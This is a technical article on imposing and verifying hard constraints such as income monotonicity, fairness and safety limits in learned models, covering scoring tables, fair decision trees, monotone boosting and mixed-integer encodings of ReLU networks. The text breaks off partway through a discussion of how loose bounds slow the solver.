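# Enforcing hard constraints in opaque learned models and verifying that they hold

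## What a hard constraint on a learned model is

A hard constraint on a learned model is a condition that the model's behaviour must satisfy for every permitted input. A learned model is a function whose parameters (the numbers inside it) an algorithm has fitted to data. Engineers have long had methods for proving that hardware and hand-written software meet an exact requirement, and researchers have adapted some of them to neural networks, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe in *When to Trust AI* (2023). Learned models are poorly suited to exact requirements because training makes a model good on average, while a hard constraint concerns its worst case.

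Credit scoring offers a simple example. Imagine a lender whose model takes three inputs, an applicant's income, debt and arrears (payments the applicant has missed), and returns a score that is higher for safer borrowers. The lender requires that the score never fall when income alone rises. With $i$ for income, $d$ for debt and $a$ for arrears,

$$f(i, d, a) \le f(i', d, a) \quad \text{whenever } i \le i', \text{ for every } d \text{ and } a.$$

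This property is monotonicity in income, and real lenders face similar requirements. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, treats monotonicity as a norm rather than a statistical finding, so a model that violates it is inadmissible however well it predicts. One reason is that US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that a non-monotone model cannot supply a reasonable explanation. Another reason is fairness to the individual. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) applies a similar rule to repayment, so that paying a bill early never lowers anyone's score.

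### How training produces a model

Training searches for the model that minimises the average loss, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong the model is on one example. With examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the problem is

$$\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Loss}(f, z_i).$$

Applicants outside the $n$ examples do not appear in this formula at all, and an error on one rare applicant barely moves the average.

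The data may even contradict the constraint. Chen and Ye (2022) point out in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* that recorded defaults do not always become more frequent as missed payments accumulate. Lenders often sell delinquent accounts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment. People with a default on record also struggle to get new credit, so they drop out of the sample. Standard machine-learning models kept violating monotonicity on the two public datasets that Chen and Ye studied.

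A decision tree is a common type of model made of nested questions. Each branch tests a condition, and each leaf gives a prediction. The lender's tree might give a score of 20 to applicants who have missed more than two payments, 80 to other applicants with incomes above 30,000, and 50 to the rest. Anyone who reads its three leaves can see that more income never lowers the score.

A neural network instead passes its inputs through layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The commonest such function in verified networks is the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give a network small enough to compute by hand. From two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ it computes

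$$z_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_3 = \sigma(z_1 + 3z_2), \quad z_4 = \sigma(-z_1 + 2z_2)$$

and returns $y_1 = z_3$ and $y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$. At the input $(1, 0)$ the four units take the values 1, 1, 4 and 1, so the outputs are 4 and −9.

Adding conditions to a minimisation problem turns it into constrained optimisation, which seeks the best value of an objective among the candidates that satisfy the conditions, called the feasible set. In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, and each condition limits such a sum. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a tree includes a certain question or whether a ReLU is switched off. Solvers split the search into cases, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues explain in *Interpretable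 Machine Learning* (2021). Within each case, they drop the whole-number requirement and solve the resulting linear program, which often shows that the case cannot contain the best answer.

These tools can search for a model, such as the most accurate tree with at most ten leaves. They can also search a finished model for violations. Chen and Ye describe one such check. It uses a mixed-integer program to find the model's smallest slope anywhere in its input space, and the model passes only if that slope is not negative.

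### Interpretable, opaque and secret models

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. The three-leaf tree qualifies, and so does a short scoring table that adds a few points for each fact about the applicant. A person can sometimes check a rule on such a model just by reading it, which is one argument for using interpretable models where rules are strict. With an opaque model, a person can read the parameters and still not know how the model will behave. Deep neural networks are the standard example. Their opacity comes mostly from their size. A person can work through the four-unit network above by hand, but not a network with a million units of the same type.

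The phrase "black box" covers both opacity and secrecy. Rudin and colleagues use it for a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that influences bail and sentencing in the United States. They call it a black box because nobody outside the company knows its formula, and add that it seems no more accurate than a decision tree with a couple of variables. *How the machine 'thinks'* identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Publication removes the secrecy and education removes the illiteracy, but neither removes the opacity that comes from the algorithms themselves, and the word "opaque" is best kept for that kind.

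A neural network with published weights is therefore still opaque. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its architecture and enough code to run it on any input, whereas users of a closed model can only send text in and get text back. Reading the downloaded weights of an open-weight model does not reveal what it will answer. Secrecy still matters for verification because proofs about a network generally start from its parameters. An outsider who can only query a closed model can test it but can't prove much about it.

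### Hard, soft and chance constraints

Write the requirement as $c(x) \le 0$, where $c(x)$ is positive exactly when the model's behaviour on $x$ breaks the rule. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, set out three strengths of constraint for robots, and the same scheme works for other models:

- A hard constraint requires $c(x) \le 0$ for every $x$ in the permitted set.
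- A chance constraint requires $\Pr(c(x) \le 0) \ge p$, where $x$ comes from a stated probability distribution.
- A soft constraint allows $c(x) > 0$ and adds a penalty to the training objective when it happens.

A penalty increases the training loss when the model violates the constraint, but training can still lead to violations if they improve accuracy enough elsewhere. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) note in *HardNet++* that such methods do not guarantee that the model will satisfy the constraint once it is in use. The model may still satisfy it, but someone has to verify that separately.

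A chance constraint gives a guarantee only relative to a particular distribution of inputs. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), on the scheduling of power plants, gives 1% as a typical allowance for violations. A lender using that allowance with 200,000 applicants a year should be ready for about 2,000 violations, and for more if a recession changes who applies. A hard constraint does not depend on a distribution, so a change in the applicants cannot weaken it as long as they stay within the permitted set.

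A chance constraint with $p = 1$ is nearly the same as a hard constraint, and Brunke and colleagues call the two identical. They differ because an event with probability zero can still be possible. If incomes vary continuously, every exact income has probability zero, so a model could violate the constraint at exactly 30,000 and nowhere else and still satisfy it with probability 1. *Optimality conditions in control problems with random state constraints* (2023) contains an example in which "with probability 1" and "for every value" give different problems. The difference seldom matters for ordinary applicants, but it could matter a good deal if someone is deliberately looking for the bad input.

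Hard constraints have drawbacks, so not every rule should be one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of a power system's voltage limits. It accepts soft constraints where the rule expresses a preference or the system can recover from a violation, such as a slight overshoot in speed. Monotonicity in credit scoring doesn't quite fit this division. One wrongly ordered pair of scores isn't catastrophic, but the rule is hard because lenders and their supervisors regard any violation as illegitimate.

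### Outputs, pairs, populations and trajectories

Constraints also differ in what a person must examine to find a violation. The simplest ones restrict each output separately, requiring $f(x)$ to lie in an allowed set for every permitted input $x$. For instance, a robot's motor command must stay within the limits of the motor, so one command outside those limits is enough to show a violation.

The lender's income rule is a relational constraint because it compares the outputs on two inputs, so one applicant's score of 62 cannot violate it alone. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) classifies monotonicity as a hyperproperty, the term in formal verification for a condition that relates several runs of the same system. In the small ReLU network, raising $x_1$ never lowers $y_1$, since neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ can fall and $z_3$ combines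 them with positive weights. Raising $x_2$ can lower $y_1$, which is 4 at $(1, 0)$ and 3 at $(1, 0.5)$. These two points together violate monotonicity in $x_2$, though neither does alone.

Rate constraints apply to a population. An example in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) requires a classifier's rate of positive predictions for men to be within ten percent of its rate for women. No single applicant or pair of applicants can violate this requirement. According to *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025), every group fairness measure can be written as a rate constraint. Because a rate depends on the set of people it is measured over, a developer can enforce the constraint exactly on a fixed dataset but can only estimate whether it will hold for next year's applicants.

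A credit-scoring model can perfectly satisfy a monotonicity constraint on income and still fail a requirement on error rates across groups. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that monotonicity fixes the direction in which an input moves the score but does not constrain those error rates.

Other constraints cover a trajectory, the sequence of states through which a system passes while the model controls it. For example, a self-driving car must stay in its lane for the whole journey. Whether it does depends on the road and the wind as well as the model, so any guarantee relies on a description of how the car responds to commands. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways of writing such constraints, which differ greatly. One of the most popular limits the expected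 total cost of a trajectory. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit, individual trajectories can still exceed that limit. If nine in ten journeys have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 10, the expected cost is 1, which satisfies a limit of 1.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the system must stay in the safe set for the entire period with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This is also much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step. If a car is safe with probability 99% at each of 100 steps and failures are independent, it completes the journey safely only about 37% of the time. The strictest formulations that Wachi and colleagues list require the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1.

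### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

A specification is the exact mathematical statement of the inputs covered and the outputs allowed. The lender's specification might cover incomes from 0 to 200,000 a year, debts from 0 to 500,000 and between 0 and 12 missed payments. For any two applicants in those ranges with the same debt and the same number of missed payments, it would require the one with the higher income to score at least as high. A counterexample is a permitted input, or here a pair of inputs, on which the model violates the specification. An example would be an applicant who earns 41,000 and scores 63, paired with an otherwise identical applicant who earns 42,000 and scores 61.

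A small error in a formula can change what it requires. The formula that Boetius and Leue print for monotonicity omits the condition that the other inputs stay fixed. Applied literally to the lender, it would compare each applicant with everyone who earns as much or more. Two people on the same income would then need identical scores, because each earns at least as much as the other, so debt and arrears could not affect the score. A program that correctly checked lending models against this formula would reject every sensible one.

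Such a checking program is a verifier. A sound verifier never reports a constraint as satisfied when the model violates it. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every constraint that holds. Some papers define completeness differently. For Boetius and Leue, it means that the verifier always terminates, and for Kwiatkowska and Zhang, that it never returns "unknown" or raises a false alarm. Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness because an unsound verifier can pass a faulty model, whereas a sound but incomplete one can only fail to approve a good model. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add that incomplete methods work better on large networks, which is a practical reason to accept them.

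### Imposing a constraint and establishing that it holds

Developers can impose a constraint at several points. During training, they can add a penalty for violations or restrict the search to parameters that satisfy the constraint. They can also choose an architecture that cannot violate it. Tan, for example, uses networks whose weights are never negative and whose non-linear functions never decrease, so raising an input never lowers the output. At run time, they can add a shield, which replaces any violating output with an allowed one. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAffNet* that corrections made only after training may give worse results than necessary, so they build the correcting layer into the network and train with it in place. Combinations are common in robotics, where the 2025 review of safe reinforcement learning recommends soft penalties in training and a hard filter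 in operation.

Whether the finished model satisfies the constraint is a separate question, and the evidence can come from proof, testing or monitoring. A proof covers every input in the specification at once, even if there are infinitely many. For example, we can prove that $y_1 \ge y_2$ for every input to the small network. Since $z_3$ and $z_4$ are ReLU outputs, neither can be negative, so $y_1 = z_3$ is at least zero and $y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$ is at most zero.

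Testing a model on chosen inputs can reveal a counterexample, and enough random samples can support a probabilistic claim. But passing every test does not show that the constraint holds on untested inputs. For this reason, Chen and Ye insist on checking all possible points, not only those in the dataset.

A runtime monitor checks the inputs, outputs or states of the system while it is in use. It checks only the cases that arise, which helps when the permitted set is too large for a proof. The income rule is awkward to monitor because each applicant has only one income, so the monitor has to rerun the model with other incomes and compare the outputs.

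## Why interpretable models are easier to constrain during training

A developer can write a rule into the training problem itself. Rudin and colleagues give a general form that extends the average-loss problem with a penalty and a constraint:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \mathrm{Penalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Constraint}(f).$$

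Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, such as all trees with at most ten leaves. The penalty, weighted by $C$, covers preferences that can be traded off against accuracy, and the constraint covers requirements that must hold regardless of accuracy. Rudin and colleagues focus on interpretability, so their constraints typically limit the size of the model, but they also list monotonicity. The lender's income rule can be written as a constraint in the same way.

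The formula makes sense for any type of model, including a deep network. The difficulty is solving it with the constraint intact, and the case for interpretable models rests on three premises:

1. In an interpretable model, behaviour over all inputs depends on a few parameters, and people know which parameter controls which behaviour.
2. A rule about all inputs therefore becomes a finite list of conditions on those parameters.
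3. A solver can impose the conditions exactly while it looks for an accurate model, or prove that no model in the class meets them.

### The income rule in three types of model

Suppose the lender uses a linear score, $f(i, d, a) = w_0 + w_i i + w_d d + w_a a$. If an applicant's income rises from $i$ to $i'$ and nothing else changes, every other term cancels:

$$f(i', d, a) - f(i, d, a) = w_i (i' - i).$$

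The difference is nonnegative for every pair exactly when $w_i \ge 0$. A linear score therefore obeys the rule if and only if this single inequality on one number holds, even though the rule covers infinitely many pairs of applicants.

A decision tree needs a few more comparisons. In the three-leaf tree described earlier, extra income can only move an applicant from the leaf that scores 50 to the leaf that scores 80, so the developer only has to check that $50 \le 80$. In a larger tree, the developer compares the scores of each pair of leaves that an applicant could move between by earning more. A tree with ten leaves has at most 45 such pairs.

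In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given applicant. Applicants who switch on the same units form a region, and within a region the network is linear. If the network has one hidden layer, with weight $u_k$ from income to unit $k$ and weight $v_k$ from unit $k$ to the score, its slope in income is

$$\sum_{k \text{ on}} v_k u_k ,$$

and the rule holds when this sum is non-negative in every region that a permitted applicant can reach. The list of conditions is still finite, but a single layer of 100 units can cut a space of three inputs into as many as 166,751 regions. Each condition also involves products of weights, and the regions move whenever training changes the weights, so nobody can write the list down in advance.

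Forbidding negative weights, as Tan does, avoids the list, but this condition is sufficient rather than necessary for a score that never falls as income rises. If $i$ is income in units of 100,000, the ReLU network $\sigma(i) - \sigma(i - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so it never falls even though one of its weights is −1. A ReLU network without negative weights cannot produce that shape because it can only bend upwards. A lender may well want a score that levels off at high incomes, and designers of monotone networks have had to find ways around this restriction.

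### Scoring tables from an integer program

A scoring system is a linear model with whole-number coefficients, so a person can add up the points by hand. Doctors have long drawn up such systems from experience. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) presents an integer program, called a Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), that derives them from data.

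The program chooses an integer coefficient $\lambda_j$ for each feature $j$. For each training example $i$ it also has a variable $\psi_i$, which is 1 if the table misclassifies the example and 0 if not. One inequality per example links the two:

$$M_i \psi_i \;\ge\; \gamma - y_i \sum_j \lambda_j x_{ij}.$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the true answer, $\gamma$ is a small margin and $M_i$ is a number large enough that $\psi_i = 1$ always satisfies the inequality. When the table classifies the example correctly by at least the margin, the right-hand side is zero or less and $\psi_i$ can be 0. Otherwise the right-hand side is positive and forces $\psi_i$ to be 1. The solver then minimises the share of misclassified examples plus a penalty for each feature used. With a penalty of 0.01, the solver keeps a feature only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

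The developer adds rules to this program as extra lines. To make a score non-decreasing in income, the developer restricts the income coefficient to $\{0, 1, \dots, 20\}$. If $\alpha_j$ is 1 when feature $j$ is in use and 0 otherwise, $\sum_j \alpha_j \le 10$ limits the table to ten features. The line $\alpha_{\text{heart attack}} + \alpha_{\text{hypertension}} \le 2\alpha_{\text{stroke}}$ allows heart attack or hypertension in the table only if stroke is also there. Sign restrictions can also speed up the solver by reducing the number of possible tables.

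Ustun and Rudin tried the method on sleep apnea with physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. The data covered 1,922 patients, about 77% of whom had some form of the condition, and 112 yes-or-no features. The physicians required the model to keep its false positive rate (the share of healthy patients it diagnoses with apnea) to at most 20%, use at most ten features, and respect known risk factors, so that hypertension, for instance, could not lower the predicted risk. Within those limits, the model had to find as many cases as possible.

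SLIM took one setting and three hours of computing. Ustun and Rudin compared it with eight standard methods, for which they tried many settings. Only the Lasso, a linear method whose penalty pushes coefficients to zero, also met all three requirements, in 12.8% of its 39,000 settings. Ridge regression, whose penalty shrinks coefficients without removing them, kept far too many features. CART, a tree-growing algorithm, never met the limit on false positives. In the figures below, the number of features is a median, and the rest are averages over ten rounds of cross-validation, each of which held back a tenth of the patients for testing.

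| Method | Features | False positives, training | False positives, test | Apnea cases found, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 10 | 19.9% | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Lasso | 9 | 10.8% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Ridge | 110 | 19.2% | 21.1% | 68.7% |
| CART | 12 | 52.3% | 57.7% | 88.6% |

SLIM found more cases than the Lasso but also raised more than twice as many false alarms on the test patients, so the 14-point gap in the last column somewhat overstates its advantage. SLIM's false-positive rate exceeded the 20% limit on new patients, reaching 34.8% in the worst round, because the limit is a rate constraint and the solver could impose it only on the patients it had. The requirements on features and signs could not fail this way because they concern the table itself, which is the same for every patient. In the final version, hypertension adds 6 points, and body mass index adds 10 points at 25 and another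 10 at 40, so neither can lower a patient's score.

The study also shows that a failed search does not prove that no suitable model exists. None of CART's 39 settings kept false positives below 20%, even though a tree with a single leaf that always predicts "no apnea" has no false positives. An integer-programming solver can prove that no model in the class meets the conditions by finding that no case has a solution even without the whole-number requirement. The developer then knows that more tuning is pointless. If the solver reaches a time limit, any table it has found by then already satisfies every condition, though it may not be the most accurate one.

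### Rule lists and fair trees

A person can read a small logical model, but that alone does not make the model satisfy a constraint. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The CORELS algorithm found the list in under a minute and proved that it minimises a weighted sum of training error and list length.

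Suppose a court required that more prior offences never turn a prediction of arrest into one of no arrest. Checking each age group shows that the list complies. Suppose the court also required that predicted risk never rise with age. The list violates this rule, because it predicts no arrest for a woman of 20 with two prior offences but arrest for a woman of 22 with the same record. Someone still has to impose the rule, but finding this counterexample by hand takes only a minute, and it is easy to see which line is responsible.

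Mixed-integer programming can take constraints into account while building a decision tree. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, fix the depth of the tree and let the solver choose the rest. One set of yes-or-no variables records which feature each question uses, and another records which leaf each person in the data reaches. Linear inequalities link the two sets so that each person reaches exactly one leaf, the one their answers lead to. The solver chooses all the questions together, whereas older algorithms such as CART choose them one at a time and never revisit earlier choices.

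Fairness is part of the objective, which is prediction error plus $\lambda$ times an index of discrimination. The index in their experiments compares people who are similar in everything except a protected attribute such as race or gender. For each person, it measures how much the predictions for their neighbours change when only neighbours from one group are counted, then adds up the differences. The program can include this index because it is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions.

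Aghaei and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets: 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan, 45,000 people in an income survey, and 10,500 people in a recidivism dataset. The protected attribute was gender in the first and race in the other two. The researchers trained on samples of 1,000 to 5,000 people and raised $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1 until discrimination on the training sample fell below 0.01%. On people held out of training, their trees came closer to zero discrimination than the alternatives and were more accurate on average, though only slightly more accurate than an earlier tree algorithm designed to reduce discrimination.

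The solver took between 15,900 and 18,400 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, while the alternatives took between 5 and 66 seconds. Aghaei and colleagues had set a limit of five hours (18,000 seconds), so on two of the three datasets the typical run must have stopped before the solver could prove its tree optimal. They argue that nobody needs to train such a model quickly, and that the solver tends to find a near-optimal tree early.

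The fairness term is a soft constraint. One could make it a hard one by using the same linear expressions to keep the index below a limit, but the limit would still apply only to the people in the training sample. The experiment does contain one hard rule that covers all inputs. Aghaei and colleagues remove the protected attribute before training, so two people who differ only in gender always get the same prediction. This rule is a condition on parameters, the kind needed here, but it is too weak because other features correlate with gender, so the tree can still treat men and women very differently as groups. They add the index to limit these group differences, which people care about more but which are harder to express as a condition on parameters.

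### Additive models and monotone splits

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(i, d, a) = \mu + f_1(i) + f_2(d) + f_3(a).$$

The curves can bend, so the model can fit patterns that a linear score misses. Raising income changes only $f_1$. The other curves cancel, as in the linear case, so the lender's rule holds exactly when $f_1$ never decreases. If $f_1$ is a step function with 20 steps, 19 inequalities between neighbouring steps are enough to enforce the rule.

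Additive models are closely related to tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of many trees. In gradient boosting, the most successful variety, each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* that if every tree splits only once, the ensemble is an additive model, because all the trees that split on income add up to one income curve. Trees of depth two add a surface for each pair of inputs, so the effect of income may depend on debt. With 20 steps for each input, one such surface needs 380 inequalities, compared with 19 for a single curve.

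Boosting software can enforce monotonicity as it grows each tree. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the algorithm rejects any split on income that would give the lower-income side a higher value than the higher-income side. This check isn't enough in deeper trees. For example, a split at an income of 30,000 might give 50 below and 60 above, and a later split on debt might divide the lower side into 75 for small debts and 30 for large ones. Applicants with small debts would then lose 15 points when their income passes 30,000, although the income split passed the check when the algorithm made it. Passing a bound down the tree prevents this. If every value on the lower side must stay at or below 55 and every value on the upper side at or above it, no later split can reverse the order. Since a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing, the ensemble is then non-decreasing in income too.

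Yang and colleagues tried monotone splits on simulated credit-card applications with seven features. They required approval to become more likely as the applicant's mortgage grew, and less likely as the applicant used up more of the available credit. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC was 0.754 without the constraints and about the same with them. This is mild evidence that the constraints don't reduce performance, since simulated data may lack the irregularities of real lending records. For comparison, they mention the explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model that had no built-in monotonicity constraint at the time. Its users could only adjust the curves after training, which risked some loss of accuracy.

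### Searching among near-equal models

The two credit models with an AUC of 0.754 illustrate a common situation, in which many different models fit the same data almost equally well. The set of all such models is the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ and $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

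$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \}.$$

Leo Breiman suggested that many problems have a large Rashomon set, which is the set of models that predict about equally well. Rudin and colleagues think this may explain why simple models do so well on tabular data, where each column is meaningful by itself. They cite a 2019 result by Semenova and others that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain interpretable models. By the same reasoning, a large set is more likely to contain a model that obeys a given rule.

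If the rule is a condition on parameters, a developer can find out whether the Rashomon set contains a compliant model by solving two optimization problems. Suppose the lender's best scoring table has an error of 18% and the lender will tolerate 19%. The developer adds the rule and solves again. If the best compliant table has an error of 18.4%, it is in the Rashomon set. If it has an error of 21%, no table in the class is both compliant and good enough, and the lender must relax the tolerance, consider a wider class of models or give up the rule. This can happen in practice because real data may contradict a rule, as Chen and Ye found with missed payments.

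Some requirements are hard to write as formulas. A doctor may recognise an unreasonable table on sight without being able to define one. The developer can then try to list the Rashomon set and let people choose from it. A search for the single best model discards any group of candidates that cannot beat the best one found so far, while a search for the Rashomon set discards only the groups that cannot come within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The resulting list may be too long to store. With 112 features and coefficients from −20 to 20, there are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ tables with at most ten features, so even a tiny fraction of them could be far too many.

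Neural networks also have alternatives that perform almost equally well, and a developer can produce some of them by retraining from different starting weights. But the developer has to verify separately that each one follows the rule, and even if a hundred fail, a compliant network could still exist.

### The cost of solving the constrained problem

Although interpretable models are easier to constrain, Rudin concedes that "solving constrained problems is generally harder than solving unconstrained problems". She adds that constraints such as sparsity, a limit on the number of features, make the problems computationally hard in the worst case. In her view, high-stakes decisions justify the effort, because the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model.

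Making the model readable adds much more difficulty than imposing the rule. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, start from logistic regression, a standard linear method. Software fits it quickly and reliably because its training problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the best solution overall. When they require whole-number coefficients and limit the number of features, the training problem becomes a mixed-integer non-linear program, which they describe as very difficult to solve. The income rule alone, $w_i \ge 0$, leaves the problem convex, so a lender who accepts decimal coefficients can impose monotonicity with almost no extra computation.

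Developers can also speed up training by giving up hard limits on error rates, such as the 20% limit in the apnea study, while keeping every condition on coefficients. Ustun and Rudin did this by replacing the direct count of errors with a smooth loss and solving the resulting problem in pieces. With five features, they found the optimal integer coefficients for ten million simulated examples in 310 seconds. Given the same computing time, the direct count produced less accurate models from about 5,000 examples upwards. The faster method scales much less well with the number of features than with the number of examples.

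Rudin and Carlson note that the neural-network training objective is highly non-convex and that the result depends on the starting weights and the step size. Gradient methods usually find a network that fits well, but they do not prove that it is the best one or that a rule is unsatisfiable. An interpretable model may take longer to train, but the developer finds out if the constraint cannot be satisfied.

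### Large models and missing concepts

Interpretable models do not stay interpretable as they grow. A tree with 1,000 leaves has up to 499,500 pairs of leaves to compare, which a computer can do easily but a person cannot. Yang and colleagues limit their interpretation method to trees of depth three, and the results can still be unwieldy. Even after pruning, their model of bicycle rentals contained 8 curves for single inputs, 37 surfaces for pairs and 46 interactions among three inputs.

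Yet monotone splits work just as well in an ensemble of deep trees that nobody can follow. So the rule is easy to impose because the model's structure matches it, whether or not a person can read the whole model. Small models tend to have such a structure for many rules at once, whereas a monotone ensemble has it for monotonicity and perhaps little else. Rudin's definition of interpretability blurs this distinction by counting a model as lightly interpretable if its form forces it to rise with one variable. This makes the claim that interpretable models are easier to constrain partly true by definition.

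The argument is weakest for raw data such as images and sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself. Rudin and Carlson mention neural networks that classified X-rays partly from writing that indicated the type of X-ray machine. If the data were in a table, the machine type would have its own column, and the developer could stop a linear model from using it by setting one coefficient to zero. In an image, the writing covers many pixels that show bone or lung in other scans. Even a linear model with one coefficient per pixel has no coefficient for the writing, so the developer cannot express the rule as a condition on the parameters.

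One response is to build a network whose last step uses recognisable concepts. Rudin and Carlson describe a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototypical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities as evidence for each species. A developer could require that greater similarity to the sparrow's head never lower the score for that species, which would again be a condition on the sign of a weight. But the similarities come from earlier layers that are as opaque as those of any other network, so the condition cannot guarantee that a high similarity means the photograph shows a sparrow's head.

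## Using a trained model inside an optimisation problem

In constraint learning, the trained model is part of the rule instead of the thing that must obey it. Suppose doctors want the chemotherapy regimen with the longest expected survival among those that keep toxicity below a limit. No formula gives the toxicity of a regimen, but past clinical trials recorded it, so a developer can train one model to predict toxicity and another to predict survival. With $x$ for the regimen, $\hat t$ and $\hat s$ for the two trained models and $\tau$ for the limit, a solver then looks for

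$$\max_{x \in X} \; \hat s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat t(x) \le \tau,$$

where $X$ contains the regimens that satisfy the ordinary rules, such as a maximum of three drugs.

Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, point out that training holds the inputs fixed and changes the parameters, whereas a solver optimising over a trained model holds the parameters fixed and changes the inputs. They also describe using a trained model in place of a known formula that is too complicated for a solver. The developer computes many values from the formula and trains a simpler model on them.

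The chemotherapy example comes from Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*. Their data covered 495 treatment groups from trials on advanced stomach cancer between 1979 and 2012, and their solver chose among 28 drugs and set the doses. They estimated that, compared with the actual treatments, the computed ones would have raised the share of patient groups within the overall toxicity limit from 84.7% to 94.1% and average survival from 10.9 to 12.1 months. These estimates come from another set of trained models, because nobody knows how patients would have fared on the computed treatments.

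### Encoding linear models, trees and networks

Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs accept only linear conditions and whole-number restrictions, so the developer has to express the trained model in that form. A linear model already has it. If $\hat t(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the toxicity limit adds one linear condition to the problem.

For a decision tree, the developer adds a variable $r_k$ for each leaf $k$, which is 1 if the regimen falls in that leaf and 0 if not. With $p_k$ for the leaf's prediction, the conditions are

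$$\sum_k r_k = 1, \qquad \sum_k p_k r_k \le \tau,$$

plus a condition for each question on the way to each leaf, such as "if $r_3 = 1$, the dose of the first drug is at most 50".

If the tree is the only learned constraint, Maragno and colleagues don't need the leaf variables. They discard every leaf whose prediction exceeds the limit and solve one problem for each remaining leaf. When the doses can take any value in a range and the other conditions are linear, each problem is a linear program, and these can run in parallel. This split is impractical for an ensemble, since 15 trees with 32 leaves each have up to $32^{15}$ combinations of leaves, so each tree keeps its own leaf variables.

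For a ReLU network, let $g$ be the weighted sum that enters a unit and $h = \max(0, g)$ the unit's output. Suppose that $L \le g \le U$ for every permitted input, with $L$ negative and $U$ positive. The developer adds a variable $\delta$, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and four inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge g, \qquad h \le U\delta, \qquad h \le g - L(1 - \delta).$$

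If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = g$, and the first then requires $g \ge 0$. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, and the second requires $g \le 0$. This is called a "big-M" formulation because $M$ traditionally denotes a constant large enough to make an inequality non-binding. Some verifiers use the same encoding to search a network for counterexamples.

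A unit needs $\delta$ only if it is undecided, meaning that some permitted inputs switch it on and others switch it off. In the four-unit network from the introduction, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the sum entering $z_1$ is $x_1 + x_2$. This is never negative, so $z_1$ equals it. The input to $z_3$, $z_1 + 3z_2$, is also never negative, so $z_3$ equals its input too. Only $z_2$ and $z_4$ are undecided, so the encoding needs two yes-or-no variables instead of four.

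| Model | Yes-or-no variables | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | One row |
| Decision tree | One per leaf | One row for the choice of leaf, one for the limit, and one condition per question on each path |
| ReLU network | One per undecided unit | One equation per unit, four inequalities per undecided unit, and one row for the limit |

### Why loose bounds slow the solver

The values of $L$ and $U$ do not affect the exact problem as long as they are valid, but they strongly affect the time it takes to solve. When the solver drops the whole-number requirement within a case, an undecided $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. In this relaxed version, the third and fourth inequalities together allow $h$ to be as large as

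$$\frac{U(g - L)}{U - L}.$$

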